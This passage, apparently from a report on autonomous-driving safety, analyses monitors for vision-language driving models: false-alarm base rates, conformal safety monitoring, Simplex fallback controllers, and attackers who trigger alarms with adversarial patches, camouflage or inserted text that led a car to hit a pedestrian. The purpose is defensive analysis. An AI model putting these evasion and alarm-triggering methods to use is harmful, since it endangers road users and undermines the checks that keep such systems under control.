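The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose the check runs twice a second, flags 1% of clean frames and catches 90% of attacked ones. It examines 7,200 frames an hour, so it raises 72 false alarms. If one frame in a million is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10^{-6}}{0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times (1-10^{-6})} \approx \frac{1}{11{,}000}$$

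One attacked frame in a million is a high rate. If each attack lasts three seconds, or six frames, the car meets one every 833 hours, or roughly every two years and three months for a person who drives an hour a day. Real attacks are probably much rarer, so an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal, but the target is demanding:

| Clean frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Alarms for each real one |
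|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | about 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 7.2 | about 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 0.72 | about 110 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0072 | about 2 |

The table assumes that the check catches 90% of attacked frames at every setting, which is unlikely because a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. Even the 1% false-alarm rate in the top row is lower than most rates from related methods. DetectorGuard raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean images, which would mean 122 false alarms an hour. MirrorCheck's rate was 8.5% in one of its better configurations, which would mean 612 an hour.

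An hourly average can also hide long stretches of false alarms. A check that flagged 0.26% of frames in good weather and 15% in bad weather would average 1% if the weather was bad 5% of the time. It would raise 19 false alarms an hour in good weather and 1,080 in bad.

### Waiting for three alarms in a row

Suppose the car responds only when the check flags three successive frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would then raise a false alarm about once every 139 hours.

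Frames half a second apart are strongly correlated. A detector that misses a cyclist half hidden by a parked van will probably miss him again in the next frame, and fog can last for the whole journey.

If a false flag is followed by another 80% of the time, and the overall rate stays at 1%, runs of false flags begin 7,200 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 14.4 times an hour. A run reaches a third frame with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the car gets about nine false alarms an hour. That is roughly 1,300 times as many as it would get if false flags were independent.

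Waiting for the third flag also delays the car's response by one second, during which the car travels 14 metres at 50 km/h and 33 metres at 120 km/h. At 50 km/h, it then needs another 23 metres to react and stop. Checking ten times a second would cut the wait to 0.2 seconds, but the three frames would be even more alike, so requiring three flags would filter out fewer false alarms.

### A limit on missed dangers

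An engineer can also set the share of dangers that a monitor may miss and then measure how many false alarms result. Marques, Fang and colleagues did this for planned paths in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). For their monitor, they show a general vision-language model a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and ask whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision.

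Without adjustment, the two models they tried flagged only 4.6% (Qwen) and 39.1% (Cosmos) of the unsafe paths. Marques and colleagues then used conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from past examples with known outcomes. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Collect $n$ past images in which the planned path led to a collision.
2. For each, calculate $r = 1-\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the path is unsafe. A high $r$ means that the monitor was close to missing the danger.
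3. Choose the share of misses to allow, $\alpha$, and set the threshold to the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest value of $r$.
4. Raise an alarm for a new image if its $r$ is no higher than the threshold.

With 856 unsafe examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 772nd smallest score. If a new unsafe image comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 857 possible ranks. The monitor misses the danger if the score is above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

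The full method estimates $\hat{p}$ with a small classifier that takes the language model's internal signals as input. It also gives more weight to past images that resemble the new one, then corrects the threshold using a separate set of examples so that the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new example could just as well have been one of the old ones. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data break this condition, because the 40,455 frames come from only 90 simulated drives and neighbouring frames are alike. The test scenarios also differed from those used to set the threshold. An attacker would break the condition on purpose by presenting images unlike the past examples. Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all unsafe paths, so the monitor could miss most collisions in one type of scene and still meet the guarantee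 by missing few in others.

In the test, the monitor flagged 89.6% of unsafe frames with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos, close to the 90% target. It also flagged 51.8% of safe frames with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos. An alarm multiplied the odds of a collision by only 1.7 to 2, and roughly three in four alarms were false even though 16% of the test frames were unsafe. At two checks a second, the monitor would raise about one false alarm every second with Qwen. The scenarios were chosen for their difficulty (sudden braking, pedestrians on the road, walls across the road), so there might be fewer false alarms on ordinary streets.

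Removing the extra weight for similar images cut Qwen's false alarms to 27.7% of safe frames, but the monitor then caught only 77.5% of unsafe ones.

For a consistency check, it would be easier to apply the same procedure to clean frames, which are plentiful, and limit the false positive rate instead. A limit of one in a million would need at least 999,999 clean frames, or about 139 hours of driving at two frames a second. Neighbouring frames are so similar that we would really need far more. We also couldn't use this limit to work out how many attacks the check catches.

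### Which output should the car believe?

The car doesn't need to know whether an alarm is due to an attack. It needs to know whether something is in its way, and the chance of that may be much higher than one in 11,000. Let $p$ be the probability that the disputed object is really there, $C_h$ the harm of hitting it and $C_b$ the harm of slowing for nothing. Slowing is the better choice when

$$p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_b$$

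If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as slowing for nothing, the car should slow whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, so it makes sense for the car to act on whichever output reports a person in its path. The case for emergency braking on a motorway is weaker, because a needless emergency stop can cause a crash and so has a much larger $C_b$.

Moderate slowing is the natural first response. Dropping from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 23 to about 10 metres. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.8 seconds to do this, during which the check can use five or six more frames and a closer view of the object. But a car that slowed like this every 50 seconds would be tiresome to ride in and difficult to drive behind.

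With a model like Alpamayo, the car could also replace the disputed sentence and plan again. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text telling the stuck Alpamayo to accelerate, it completed the suburban route in every trial. This worked because the road was empty. When they inserted similar text with a pedestrian in the lane, the car usually hit the pedestrian, so a system should not delete a hazard from the text just because the detector failed to find it.

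### Handing over and stopping

The car could also switch to a simpler controller, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one with LMDrive in *Causal Scene Narration*. They mainly propose a program that gives the driving model sentences such as "Turn left, but yield to the pedestrian", and they added a monitor to see whether the program and the monitor worked well together.

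The monitor compares the navigation command with the planned path. If the last planned point is $x$ metres to the side and $y$ metres ahead, the direction of the path is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{x}{y}$$

For a left turn, the path must point at least 20 degrees to the left, so a final point 10 metres ahead must be at least 3.6 metres to the left. The rule applies only before the car enters the junction. Halfway through a turn, the rest of the path is nearly straight ahead of the car, and the monitor would wrongly flag it as contradicting the command.

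When the monitor finds a conflict, or the car is stuck, a rule-based controller takes over for at least a second. It drives 40% slower and stays 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. In the simulator, the controller had access to the true position of every road user. In a real car, it would have to rely on sensors, and perhaps on the same detector that caused the alarm.

The table shows results for a version of LMDrive with additional training. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. An infraction score of 1 means the car committed no infractions.

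| Configuration | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 32.49 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| Direction-conflict monitor | 33.17 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| Emergency braking monitor | 22.02 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| Scene narration | 40.45 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| Scene narration and direction-conflict monitor | 35.74 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The direction-conflict monitor did not demonstrably help. On its own, it raised the driving score by 0.68 points, well within the margin of error, and with the narration it lowered the score by 4.71 points. It never detected a conflict in the 96 runs for which Li and colleagues logged its decisions, so the fallback controller never took over.

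The study attributes the lower score to the limits that the monitor's software placed on steering and throttle at all times. The narration gave LMDrive earlier warning of hazards and made it steer around them more sharply, but the steering limit cut those manoeuvres short. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a handover would be safe, but it does show that a monitor can make driving worse without raising an alarm.

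Frequent alarms can make driving worse, as they did with the emergency braking monitor, which braked hard whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below two seconds. False alarms made the car stop and restart repeatedly until the simulator ended routes because the car was blocked. The driving score fell by 32%. The infraction score also got worse, so the extra stops did not make the driving safer by that measure.

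Stopping can still be right if the detector reports a person a few metres ahead. If the contradiction is about a distant sign, stopping in a live lane is likely to do more harm than good. The conformal monitor offers a way to grade the response, because it can return "safe" and "unsafe" together when the evidence is unclear. About two-thirds of its alarms were of this kind, and Marques and colleagues suggest that these could trigger a different recovery. A car might slow gently for unclear alarms and brake firmly only for a clear "unsafe".

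### Attackers who want the alarm

If an alarm makes the car stop, an attacker can stop the car by setting one off. This is easier than hiding a pedestrian without setting off an alarm, because then both the driving model and the detector have to miss the pedestrian. To set off an alarm, the attacker only has to make one of them, whichever is easier to fool, wrong about something important enough to trigger it.

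An attacker could use published methods to trigger the alarm deliberately. The camouflage that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested misled a vehicle detector much more than it misled fine-tuned vision-language models, so a parked car with such a pattern could cause the detector and the driving model to contradict each other in every vehicle that passes. Guo and colleagues' patches could also cause a contradiction by making the driving model report a stop sign that the detector doesn't find.

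The attacker might want to rob a stationary lorry, block a junction or cause a rear-end collision. They could also trigger repeated alarms to prepare for a more serious attack. If a fleet operator raises the alarm threshold because the cars keep stopping on one street, the check may miss an attack that hides a pedestrian there.

Anyone can stop a cautious car by stepping in front of it, and a patch that makes the driving model report a stop sign that isn't there may stop a car even if it has no check. The check gives an attacker another way to stop the car, by fooling the detector when the driving model is right and the car would otherwise have driven on. A printed pattern can do this all day without anyone standing in the road, and it may affect every car with the same software.

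If the car's systems disagree about an obstacle, the car can continue slowly when lidar shows an empty road. For a disputed stop sign, a map can show whether one belongs at that junction. Operators can also compare logs from many cars and inspect places where alarms recur, where they may find a malicious poster or just a confusing advertisement. Until someone has looked, a car that stops in front of the poster may be stuck there with the alarm still active, whereas slowing down would get it past.
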